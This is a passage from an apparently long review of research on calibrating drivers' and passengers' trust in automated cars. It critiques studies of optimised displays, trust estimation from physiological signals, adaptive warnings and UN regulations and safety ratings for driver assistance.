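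People's final designs remained quite different from one another, which the researchers take as a sign that the optimiser had personalised them. They call this finding preliminary because the records of the designs were incomplete for some participants. Even with complete records, the differences could come from random ratings rather than strong personal preferences. If a rider's ratings were pure noise, the optimiser would still produce a design for her, and it would probably differ from everyone else's.

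Researchers could test whether personalisation helps by having each person ride with their own final design and with a stranger's, without telling them which was which. If people rated their own designs no higher, there would be little point in personalising the displays.

Even people who were happy with their optimised displays wanted more control, so Colley and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary settings menu and letting the optimiser work from the user's choices. They also warn that continual changes could cause problems for a driver who has got used to the display's layout. They measured only opinions, so they could not tell whether the changes affected how well people watched the road.

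### A spoken assistant

*ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to an assistant that speaks without waiting for a command. Nineteen people drove manually in virtual reality, and on each journey the assistant intervened to direct them to a parking space. The software adjusted the alert volume, the dashboard glow, the transparency of an on-screen symbol and how much the assistant did by itself. This last setting had five levels, ranging from leaving everything to the driver to simply acting. The levels in between included asking for approval and acting unless the driver objected.

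The optimiser's objectives were low mental demand, high predictability and high usefulness, and did not include trust. All three ratings improved over successive journeys. But each person made the same journey 28 times, and practice alone would probably make it less demanding and the assistant more predictable.

Susak and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they are helping to improve a design may report improvement whether or not the design gets better. They propose mixing in random designs as a control. If ratings rise just as much with random designs, the rise can't be attributed to the optimiser. They also suggest running the optimiser several times with the same person to see whether it reaches the same result.

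Users' ratings might well not be enough to set some parts of the display. Four participants concentrated so much on the sounds that they missed visual differences. Their ratings can't have depended much on the glow or the symbol, but the software still had to choose values for both.

In a second condition, the researchers used a personality questionnaire to fix how much the assistant did by itself, and the optimiser adjusted only the other three settings. Ratings of predictability and usefulness were high from the start and stayed high. These ratings seem to support asking a few questions beforehand instead of searching by trial and error, but a single default for everyone might have worked about as well, because the questionnaire assigned 14 people to "act unless the driver objects" and the other five to the neighbouring step, "ask for approval".

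Preferences can also depend on the journey. One participant pointed out that a driver might want free street parking instead of the paid space the assistant had picked. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when a proactive in-car agent should speak, notes that how people receive information depends on the driving situation as well as the person. A setting learned from 28 trips to a car park may not suit other journeys, such as the school run.

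### An objective that rewards calibration

An optimiser can improve only what its designers measure, so to make it favour accurate trust, they would have to vary how well the car drives and compare that with how well riders think it drives. The experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues suggest a simple way to make this comparison. People estimated the software's accuracy as a percentage, and the researchers knew the true figure was 80%.

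In a driving simulator, riders could encounter several kinds of situation, such as a junction in clear weather and the same junction in fog. Before each one, they would estimate how many times out of 100 the car would get through without help. The optimiser would then look for the display with the smallest error:

*E*(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σ*ₖ* [*a* · max(0, *pₖ* − *cₖ*) + *b* · max(0, *cₖ* − *pₖ*)]

Here *x* is the display's design and *K* is the number of kinds of situation. For each kind *k*, *pₖ* is the rider's estimate of the car's success rate and *cₖ* is the true rate, which the researchers set. The weights *a* and *b* are the penalties for each point of overestimation and underestimation, respectively. A designer might choose *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 for a Level 2 driver, and perhaps the reverse for a Level 4 passenger.

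Suppose the car succeeds 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. Three displays might then produce these estimates:

| Display | Estimate, clear | Estimate, fog | Average estimate | Error, equal weights | Error, overestimates count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 95 | 95 | 95 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| Alarming | 60 | 60 | 60 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Informative | 90 | 65 | 77.5 | 5 | 10 |

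An optimiser that maximised people's confidence in the car would choose the reassuring display, whereas one that minimised *E* would choose the informative display with either set of weights, even though that display lowers average confidence.

These estimates measure what people believe about the car's ability, which shapes trust but isn't the same thing. For a driver who has to supervise, designers would also want to measure behaviour, for example with this score:

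*R*(*x*) = ½ [*P*(driver steps in when the car needs help) + *P*(driver leaves the car alone when it copes)]

A driver who never steps in and one who steps in every time both score ½, so a display can't do well just by making people more trusting or more suspicious. The software could minimise *E* and mental workload while maximising *R*, since the method already handles several goals at once. Researchers could still ask about trust and comfort without optimising for them.

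If riders needed four 33-second rides to judge each design, testing 15 designs would take 33 minutes of riding, compared with about 8 minutes in OptiCarVis. Even then, four rides would be far too few to measure *R* well, especially if the car rarely needed help. Answering so many questions would also tire people, which is one reason these researchers hope to use signals such as heart rate instead.

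Riders would also remember what they learned while using earlier designs. Someone who discovers with the third design that the car performs poorly in fog will still know it with the fourth, even if the fourth display is blank. Researchers could limit this effect by telling riders that each design belongs to a different car and giving each car different weaknesses. They could also test the winning designs on new people.

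The simulated display would have to use only information a real car could have. A display that read the success rates from the simulator could score almost perfectly by showing "60%" whenever fog appeared. A real car would have to estimate that figure and could be wrong.

It would be irresponsible to make a car fail on public roads to evaluate its display, so this kind of optimisation belongs in the simulator. Passengers' ratings of their own rides are better suited to adjusting matters of taste, such as voice volume or screen brightness.

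## Can the car estimate a person's trust and adjust what it shows?

Sensors can detect some signs of how much a person trusts a car, but the published accuracy figures make this look easier than it is. In one simulator study, a model that was right 82% of the time missed more than two-thirds of the moments when drivers reported low trust. Messages triggered by signs of overtrust have shown some promise, but mainly in simulators and online tasks, so it is unclear how well they would work on real roads. The car would also need a good estimate of its own capability, because high trust is a problem only when it exceeds what the car can do.

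An optimiser that learns from ratings has to keep asking people questions. Sensors could replace the questions and let the display change during a ride, in a loop like this:

1. Sensors record the person's behaviour and bodily signals, such as where she looks and how fast her heart beats.
2. Software estimates her trust from these signals.
3. It compares the estimate with how well the car can handle the present situation.
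4. It chooses what to show: perhaps a warning if her trust seems too high, an explanation if it seems too low, and nothing new otherwise.
5. It observes her response and starts again.

A mistake in either estimate can produce the wrong message. If the software overestimates how well the car copes with fog, it may reassure a driver who was right to be nervous.

Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, proposed such a loop for Level 3 cars. It identifies when a driver trusts the car too much or too little and changes how the car communicates to warn or encourage them. The researchers found that trust rose among undertrusting drivers and fell among overtrusting ones, and that periods of miscalibration became about 40% shorter. This is the most direct evidence that such a loop can work.

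### What the signals reveal

Gaze, heart rate, skin conductance and takeovers can all change for reasons other than trust. Even the direction of their relationship with trust can differ between studies.

*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) found that a higher maximum heart rate and higher skin conductance predicted more trust. An earlier study it describes had found lower skin conductance in people who trusted the car more. Participants in the 2022 study were playing Tetris, and the researchers suggest that those with a reliable car may have enjoyed the game more. A system trained on these drivers might therefore classify a frightened passenger as trusting.

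Studies also differ on which signals are most useful. Maximum heart rate was the most useful in the Tetris experiment. But in *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for estimating trust and comfort, heart rate contributed least and facial expressions most. One of the dataset's "driving events" was a funny podcast, which could change a passenger's expression without changing how well the car drives.

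Measuring brain activity has not yet solved this problem. Li, Hu and colleagues recorded the brain activity and gaze of 13 people in a simulator (*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, 2026). The automated car first drove normally, then aggressively and hesitantly in random order. Aggressive driving significantly lowered trust and hesitant driving did not (p = 0.77), but electrical activity at the front of the brain weakened during both.

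Gaze was also misleading, because it changed most in the hesitant drive, where trust hardly fell. The number of long fixations, in which the eyes rest on one spot for more than 0.4 seconds, rose from 115 in the normal drive to 134 in the aggressive one and 201 in the hesitant one. Li and colleagues suggest that the long fixations may reflect reduced trust in the car's decisions. A simpler possibility is that the hesitant car crept and stopped, so it took longer to cover the same route and gave people more time to stare.

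### How accurate are the predictions?

A useful test would be to train the model on some people and then have it predict the trust of others. Without this, a model may do well by learning each participant's resting pulse or usual posture, which wouldn't help with a new customer.

| Study | People | Measure of trust | Result | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues, 2022 | 59 students in a simulator | A rating every 25 seconds, reduced to high or low | 81.6% accuracy | None reported |
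| Bhalla and colleagues | 31 people in a simulator | Ratings after events, with the gaps filled in | 94.4% accuracy over ten levels | None reported |
| *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics* | 138 people online | A rating after each junction | About 30% less squared error than one model for everyone | Not fully, because each person's own ratings determined their group |
| Li and colleagues | 13 people in a simulator | A questionnaire after each drive | No prediction model | – |

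In the 2022 study, Ayoub and colleagues counted ratings of 5 or more out of 10 as trust and lower ratings as distrust. By this rule, 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were trust, so a program that ignored the sensors and always predicted "trust" would have been right 78% of the time. Its F1 score would have been 0.88, only 0.01 below the model's.

The published figures imply that the model correctly identified only about 152 of the 484 low ratings, or 31%. When it predicted low trust, it was right about two-thirds of the time. With equal numbers of high and low ratings, its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the signals contained some information about trust.

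The model may also have partly learned to recognise the experiment's conditions. The researchers used the same three conditions as Avetisyan and colleagues, but left the false-alarm group out of the model because its trust was not significantly lower. Average trust in the other two groups was 7.97 with a reliable car and 5.60 with one that missed hazards. These groups also differed in how often they had to stop playing Tetris and take over, which could affect their pulse and gaze regardless of how much they trusted the car.

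The 94% accuracy in TRUCE-AV needs even more caution. Participants gave at most 17 trust ratings each over two drives of 11 to 12 minutes. Bhalla and colleagues filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between ratings, so a drop from 8 to 4 became a gradual decline even if a truck had caused it instantly. They then cut the recordings into ten-second windows, each starting a tenth of a second after the last, which gives roughly 800 nearly identical neighbouring windows for every real rating. If neighbouring windows were in both the training and the test data, the model could score well by matching each test window to its near-copy in the training data.

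Results for comfort support this suspicion. Participants reported discomfort continuously with a hand-held lever, so there were no gaps between ratings to fill. With the same signals and window length, the best model explained only 17% of the variation. Comfort may be harder to predict for other reasons, but near-copies would help a model most when its target changes slowly, as the filled-in trust ratings do.

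Grouping people may reduce how much data a car needs about each person. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* divided participants into 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical" people. The skeptics started with less trust and lost it faster when the car braked late. Separate models for the two groups predicted trust better than one general model. Splitting people by age, gender or driving style helped little or not at all.

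Part of this improvement came from the grouping itself, since sorting people by their trust ratings makes the ratings within each group more similar. The separate models also better predicted when people would want to take over, which the sorting explains less easily. A car would have to learn which group a new driver belonged to, and the researchers used the driver's own trust ratings for that. They suggest that a small amount of data from each driver might be enough.

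A driver's trust may also change differently from one trip to the next. *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, a Purdue University thesis, found that trust dynamics differed between two simulator sessions a week apart, though a single model might capture both.

Even if a system could predict people's ratings perfectly, its designers would still have to decide whether to predict ratings or takeovers. In the earlier video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, ratings soon followed the car's accuracy, but people's choices about taking over still reflected whether they had first seen it succeed or fail. A system trained on ratings and one trained on takeovers could therefore produce different estimates for the same driver.

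### Choosing what to show when trust is hidden

Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, worked out how a car could choose what to show without ever observing trust directly. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for making a series of decisions when the thing that matters is hidden. It has these parts:

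- The **states** are hidden. Trust is either low or high, and so is mental workload, which gives four combinations.
- The **observations** are whether the driver is relying on the automation or has taken over, and whether she is looking at the road, a vehicle, a pedestrian, the pavement or something else.
- The **action** is to show or hide coloured boxes around cars and pedestrians.
- The **transition probabilities** describe how likely each state is to follow from the last one, given the boxes and the situation.
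- The **observation probabilities** describe how likely each behaviour is in each state.
- The **reward** defines which combinations of trust and reliability are good.

At every step, the software updates its belief, a probability for each state. If *b*(*s*) is the old probability of state *s*, the new one after action *a* and observation *o* is

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s′*) Σ*ₛ* *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

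The sum predicts the next state, and the first factor corrects that prediction using what the driver did. The ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Here is an invented example that ignores workload. The software gives a 70% probability that trust is high. With the boxes on, high trust stays high 90% of the time and low trust becomes high 20% of the time, so the prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. Then the driver takes over. If she does this 10% of the time when her trust is high and 60% of the time when it is low, the probability of high trust falls to

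(0.69 × 0.1) / (0.69 × 0.1 + 0.31 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

The reward makes the method aim for calibration rather than for as much trust as possible:

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High trust | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The software then searches for the rule for when to show the boxes, called a policy, that gives the highest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Workload isn't part of the reward, but it affects the policy because it influences how trust changes.

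Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities from data on ten people aged 18 to 30. Each took eight simulated drives through a city and could brake and take over at any time. In the fitted model, the boxes tended to slow the decline of trust but also to increase workload. The resulting policy always showed the boxes when reliability was low. When reliability was higher and there were no pedestrians, it hid them in some states to reduce the driver's workload.

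The loop's design is clear, but the fitted model has little to do with trust as an attitude. The researchers defined high trust as the state in which people are more likely to rely on the automation. In the fitted model, people with low trust always took over and people with high trust almost never did, so the trust estimate provides little more information than a record of whether the automation was on. As soon as a driver relies on the automation, the estimated probability of high trust jumps to 100%, even if she is terrified and has her foot over the brake.

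The workload measure has a similar problem. High workload was the state in which people's gaze was more spread out, including over pedestrians and the pavement. Drivers look at pedestrians when there are some, so the finding that pedestrians increase workload may partly follow from this definition.

Reliability also had an odd definition. It was high if the car stopped more than 15 metres before the stop line, and low if it stopped within 5 metres of the line or crossed it. The researchers compare this to how aggressively a car drives. A very cautious car could therefore count as highly reliable even if it often failed to see cyclists.

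The policy for low reliability also seems to conflict with the reward. In the fitted model, the boxes kept trust high when the car stopped too close to the line, which is the combination the reward penalises. Akash and colleagues argue that the boxes let drivers make an informed decision. That's a good reason to show them, but the reward doesn't measure whether decisions are informed.

Rewards also lost almost two-thirds of their value with each second of delay, so a benefit five seconds away counted for less than 1% of its full value. Such a policy can respond to events at a junction but can't plan how to teach a driver about the car over a week.

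The researchers chose the model's structure by testing it on junctions that weren't used to fit it, but the data came from the same ten people. They calculated the policy but had not yet tested it on drivers, which they planned to do later. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) used the same approach to vary how much a machine revealed about its recommendations, observing whether people accepted them and how fast they responded. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) used it to plan the drive instead of controlling the display.

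### Warning people who rely too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, looked only at people's choices instead of measuring their trust. Suppose a machine does a task correctly with probability *P*(auto) and a person with probability *P*(man). Someone who leaves the task to the machine when *P*(man) > *P*(auto) counts as overtrusting it, and someone who does the task by hand when *P*(man) < *P*(auto) counts as undertrusting it.

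They tested the rule for overtrust with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could rely on the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time once a thunderstorm began. People who examined the pictures themselves were right about 86% of the time in the storm. The program gave a cue if someone chose the automatic inspection during the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

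Of the 194 people who took part, 116 completed enough checkpoints to be included:

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

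Only the written message led people to inspect by hand significantly more than they did with no cue. It also significantly improved how well people and the drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, although the differences in the percentage of correct results were not significant.

People in the group without cues hardly changed what they did, even though an indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability and the storm was hard to miss. A display can evidently give people the right information without much changing how far they rely on the automation.

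The experiment doesn't establish that people judged the drone better after the message. If they had ignored the drone's condition and inspected a random 63% of the roads by hand, they would have been right 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% ≈ 73% of the time, which is close to their actual accuracy. No comparison group got the same message at random, or a single message when the storm began, so the benefit may have come from the wording rather than from detecting who was overtrusting. Okamura and Yamada did not test a cue for undertrust.

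The rule would need to change for cars. A Level 3 driver who lets the car drive so she can answer e-mail isn't overtrusting it just because she drives slightly better. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *P*(man) by a number below 1 for people who would rather do something else. If she succeeds 99% of the time, the car 95% and the multiplier is 0.9, her adjusted figure is 89%, below the car's, so the program no longer warns her. That may be reasonable at Level 3, but it would be dangerous at Level 2, because her wish to answer e-mail doesn't make the car any safer without supervision.

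### When most warnings go to the wrong people

If few drivers overtrust the car, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag people who don't. For example, if 100 of 1,000 drivers overtrust the car, a detector with 80% sensitivity would correctly flag 80 of them. If it also had 80% specificity, it would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
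| Overtrust the car | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not overtrust it | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 people flagged, or about 31%, overtrust the car. The other 180 get a warning they don't need. Some may start to doubt a car they had judged correctly, and those who already trusted it too little may switch the automation off. Others may learn to ignore the warnings, including the ones they need.

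Whether such warnings help depends on how harmful overtrust is compared with undertrust. Suppose each warning lowers trust by 10 points on the earlier imaginary scale from 0 to 100, and no warning moves anyone from overtrust to undertrust. The warnings remove 80 × 10 = 800 points of overtrust and create 180 × 10 = 1,800 points of undertrust. They are worthwhile only if a point of overtrust is at least 1,800 / 800 = 2.25 times as harmful as a point of undertrust. That may well be true for a Level 2 driver, but probably not for a nervous passenger in a robotaxi.

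Repeated checks make false alarms much more noticeable. If the software checked every 25 seconds, as often as the students rated their trust in the Tetris experiment, it would check 144 times an hour. With 80% specificity, a driver whose trust was exactly right would get about 29 false warnings an hour.

Requiring two positive results before giving a warning would help if the errors were independent. The detector would then flag 64 of the 100 overtrusting drivers and 36 of the other 900, so 64% of the warnings would be right. But if a driver's heart is racing because of a game, it will probably still be racing at the next check, and the detector would then repeat its error.

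Designers can also word the message to allow for the likelihood of error in the trust estimate. "Fog ahead, please watch the road" is useful to a Level 2 driver whatever her level of trust, but "You are relying on the car too much" is insulting if the estimate is wrong. Mistaken reassurance would be worse than either, since it could persuade a driver who was rightly watching the road to look away.

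### When should the car speak?

A correct message can still come at a bad moment. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people aged 19 to 30 ride as passengers in virtual reality while they watched the road or used a phone. On one set of rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On the other, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle at once, waited 20 seconds before reporting a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and didn't mention a pedestrian crossing, roadworks or a mild slowdown.

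| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Every event announced | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

People found the selective voice much less intrusive but less useful, mainly because it left out some events. Delayed messages were about as useful as immediate ones. Average trust was almost identical, but individuals differed greatly. The more people had trusted automated vehicles before the ride, the more the selective voice raised their trust ratings compared with the constant one (*r* = 0.72).

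The reported figures imply that someone one standard deviation above average in initial trust rated the selective voice about 1.1 points higher on trust than the constant one, while someone one standard deviation below average rated it about 1.1 points lower. This is better evidence for adapting to the individual than the earlier simulator study of wary and confident passengers, because the better option here seems to depend on the person. Participants' comments suggest why. Some didn't need to hear about things they could see through the windscreen, while one said the announcement of the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too".

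The experiment supports asking people about their trust before a ride, rather than estimating it from their pulse. Hamid and colleagues fixed the voice's behaviour in advance, so no software adapted to anyone during the rides. The ratings contain some noise or contrast between the two sets of rides, because both voices announced the emergency vehicle in the same way and at the same moment, yet people rated the interruption at 1.90 with one and 2.46 with the other. The experiment also did not test whether either voice made trust more accurate, and a wary passenger might prefer constant announcements only because they are soothing.

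### From the simulator to the road

On the road, a car's own messages would affect the signals it uses to estimate trust. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that she understands the situation or only that she is doing what the car asked. Software trained on drivers who looked up without being asked could easily misread it.

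Feng therefore argues that researchers should test these systems with new ways of communicating as well as new drivers. Feng also wants some messages assigned at random in simulators. Otherwise, prompts may seem helpful only because the system gave them in easier situations or to more responsive people. Another approach is to predict a message's effect instead of the person's state. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, which estimates how likely a person is to rely on a machine with and without information about the machine's confidence, then uses these estimates to decide whether to show that information.

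A trial in a real car would also need a measure of trust that the loop doesn't use. Suppose the software treats looking at the road as a sign of lower trust, and its warnings tell people to look at the road. Its estimate of their trust will fall after every warning, even if their opinion of the car hasn't changed.

The car's capability, the other half of the comparison, may be even harder to estimate. In the drone experiment, the researchers set the machine's reliability themselves. Okamura and Yamada believe a real system could calculate its reliability from models of its sensors and software, but they leave this problem aside. In the Philadelphia crash described earlier, software comparing the driver's trust with what the car had detected would have had no sign of the stopped car until just before impact.

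A manufacturer could instead estimate capability from the records of many cars, for example by counting how often drivers had to intervene in heavy rain. This would reveal common weaknesses, but estimating the rate of rare failures takes much more data. A manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent encounters with a situation, all without a failure, to be 95% confident that the car fails less than once in 10,000 such encounters. A software update that changes the car's ability could then make some of those records out of date.

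For many warnings, the car may not need to estimate trust. If there is good evidence that the car handles fog badly, it can warn every driver when fog is coming. Without that evidence, an estimate of the driver's trust won't reveal the danger. The estimate is most useful for choosing who should get a message that would help some people but distract or frighten others.

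## What should stay the same for every user, and who should decide?

Everyone who uses a particular kind of automated car should learn who is driving, when they have to act and what the car can't do, whatever their settings or the car's estimate of their trust. People can reasonably choose most of the rest for themselves. UN rules already require much of this in Level 2 and Level 3 cars, but they deal less well with what the car can't do than with who is driving and when the user has to act. Makers can also meet the UN's Level 2 rule on overreliance by fitting the required messages and monitoring, without showing that anyone's trust has become more accurate.

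### Why some information should not adapt

Suppose a car stops giving fog warnings to drivers it classifies as careful. If one of them drives into fog and gets no warning, she can't tell whether the car hasn't detected the fog or has withheld the warning. If every driver always gets the warning, she can at least infer from its absence that the car hasn't detected any fog.

Showing every user the same core information also limits the damage from a wrong estimate of someone's trust. The trust model in the Tetris experiment missed more than two-thirds of the low ratings. It might be good enough for choosing which users are told about a yellow light, but using it to choose who gets a takeover request would be reckless.

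People learn to ignore messages they see repeatedly. That is a good reason to limit the core information, but a poor one for removing parts of it for selected drivers. The form can still vary. A deaf driver could feel a vibration where others hear a tone, and a blind taxi passenger needs speech. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, so the core information becomes whether the car is in difficulty and how to stop it or reach help.

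### What the UN rules require

Many countries, including those of the EU, approve new car models under UN regulations, two of which cover the cars discussed here. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to Level 2 driver assistance. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

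| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | Whether assistance is active or on standby, in a form nobody could confuse with the status of an automated driving system | A steering wheel or vehicle symbol with "A" or "AUTO", plus a signal near the driver's line of sight |
| When to act | Requests to put hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, then an order to take control | A picture of hands on a steering wheel, with sound or vibration, which must escalate within 4 seconds |
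| What the car can't do | Failures it has detected, and limits it detects that it has reached or is approaching | Failures that stop it from meeting the regulation's requirements |

Neither list of compulsory information includes the detected road users, their predicted movements or the car's uncertainty. Regulation 171 does require the car to announce planned manoeuvres and those that need the driver's confirmation. Otherwise, manufacturers can choose whether to include most of the content that the experiments tested.

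The regulations are more detailed about where drivers look. When a driver looks away for 5 seconds, Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to request that she look back. If she doesn't respond, the car must escalate the request within another 3 seconds and begin stopping no more than 10 seconds after that. The sequence can take 18 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers 600 metres.

For this purpose, the dashboard and instrument panel don't count as places a driver should be looking, so a driver studying an animation of the surrounding traffic there is legally considered to be looking away. This sensibly limits how much drivers can be expected to read on a Level 2 display, but it is a problem for any design that relies on them comparing the screen with the road.

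A glance back at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count as renewed attention, which is how long the San Antonio driver's final glance lasted before his Ford hit the stopped car. But under the regulation, the necessary time also depends on the situation, and makers must have some way of dealing with repeated short glances away. Whether a compliant system would have detected his inattention depends on how strictly the maker and its approval authority apply those requirements. UNECE also concedes that such systems can't directly assess whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

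At Level 3, the car checks instead that the driver could take over. Within the last 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. When the car requests a takeover, it must also suspend any film or game on its own screens. This rule is fixed and overrides the user's preference.

Limits that the car cannot detect are harder to handle. Regulation 171 lets a maker sell a system with such limits if it documents them and convinces the approval authority that they don't make the system unsafe. The car can't warn the driver when it crosses one of these limits, so she has to know about them beforehand. The maker must provide this information free and in plain language, but UNECE admits that no regulation can guarantee she reads it. A display could help by repeating the known limits where they are likely to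 apply, for example by reminding her of a limit involving stationary vehicles when the car approaches roadworks at night.

Meanwhile, Level 2 systems are becoming more capable, which the introduction to Regulation 171 identifies as a cause of overreliance. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed rules that let them do more. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), by the European road safety group ETSC, criticised the decision for allowing features that the rules had previously restricted. An April proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, would let cars omit hands-on requests on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. With fewer reminders to hold the wheel, drivers would depend more on the status display to know that they are still in charge.

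### The new rules for automated driving

The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June, and UN News expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends. This fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

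The forum also approved a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, under a separate agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), it covers the safety of interactions between the user and the car. But each country decides how much of it to adopt. China is preparing its own compulsory national standard. According to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), this adds provisions on training and informing users, to prevent misuse.

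Regulation 185 is less prescriptive than a list of compulsory symbols. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describe it as relying more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is the maker's argued evidence that the system is acceptably safe. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but the company that profits from the car also assembles most of the evidence about its safety.

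Even the handover of control remains under discussion. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed several changes:

- Signals to more than one sense would begin with the handover and continue until it ended.
- If the car had started the handover and the user wasn't responding as expected, the warnings would escalate.
- The car would suspend films and similar activities at the start, as Regulation 157 already requires for lane keeping.
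- If the car called off the handover, it would promptly tell the user so and give the reason.

The last proposal would require one kind of explanation. This is easy to defend, because a driver who has just put down her laptop needs to know whether she is now driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, final drafts of the next round of amendments are due by January 2029, so a maker designing a display now can't assume these details will stay the same.

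### What safety ratings reward

Ratings can push carmakers further than the legal minimum. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, began grading Level 2 systems in 2020 on how well they assist the driver and how well they keep the driver engaged. A car's assistance score could not count for more than its engagement score. Tesla's Model 3 earned 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, so only 36 of its assistance points counted. This comes close to rewarding calibration, since a carmaker gains nothing from a more capable system unless the car also does more to keep the driver engaged.

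Euro NCAP's 2026 rules also award points for one kind of adaptation, in which a car's safety systems become more sensitive when cameras detect that the driver isn't paying attention. Cameras can observe attention fairly directly, and this adaptation only adds protection.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards on Level 2 systems. Of the 14 systems it assessed in March 2024, it rated 11 poor and none good. Its criteria include how well the car monitors the driver and how quickly the car's reminders escalate. A maker that gave apparently reliable drivers more time before a reminder could lose points, so the ratings limit adaptation that increases risk.

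Neither organisation measures whether drivers' trust is accurate. A carmaker can do well in both ratings if its car detects when drivers stop watching, even if the display teaches them nothing about fog.

### Several people and one screen

A car often carries people who need different things from the same display. In the *When2Talk* experiment, wary passengers gave higher trust ratings to a voice that announced everything, while confident passengers gave higher ratings to one that left things out. If a wary and a confident passenger share a taxi, a voice set for their average will suit neither particularly well. Headphones or a phone would let each choose how much to hear, but a warning that affects both should still come through the loudspeaker.

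Access needs should take priority over personal preferences. If a blind passenger needs to hear which side is safe to get out on, the car should make a brief announcement even if a companion prefers quiet.

The conflict is more serious when one of the occupants is driving. A nervous passenger in a Level 2 car might like a large animation that marks every detected vehicle. The driver can see it too, and she may come to believe that the car is watching the road for her. The driver's role should determine what appears on any screen she can see.

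Stored preferences are also risky when people share a car. A woman who has owned a car for two years may reasonably have turned off most of its announcements, but if her father borrows it, he won't hear them either, and he lacks her experience with the car. Regulation 171 requires the assistance to be off at every new start, whatever the last driver chose. A maker could treat reduced information the same way, restoring the full display at each start unless there is good evidence that the same person is driving.

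### Can users hide what they need to see?

Drivers who think the car has few limits are probably the most likely to turn off warnings about them. If a settings menu lets them do so, the people whose trust the warnings would correct can stop seeing them, and would still say in a survey that they were satisfied.

There are reasons to let drivers turn off warnings. Adults make riskier decisions than this about their own safety, and a driver who finds a warning infuriating may stop using the assistance or cover the camera. But at Level 2, other people bear much of the risk. All three people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes were in other vehicles. A robotaxi passenger who hides the picture of the traffic, by contrast, endangers almost nobody, because she isn't supervising the car.

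Under Regulation 171, the car must signal a change in the speed limit with a sound or vibration. The driver may switch that signal off permanently, but the limit itself must stay on the display. If this rule were applied more widely, drivers could choose how a core message reaches them, and how insistently, but they could not block it altogether. Takeover requests would need a stricter rule because a driver reading e-mail would miss a silent one.

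### The maker's interest

The company that designs the display usually gains when people trust the car more, because they buy it, subscribe to its features or book another ride. The company also knows more than anyone else about the car's failures and decides which ones the display shows.

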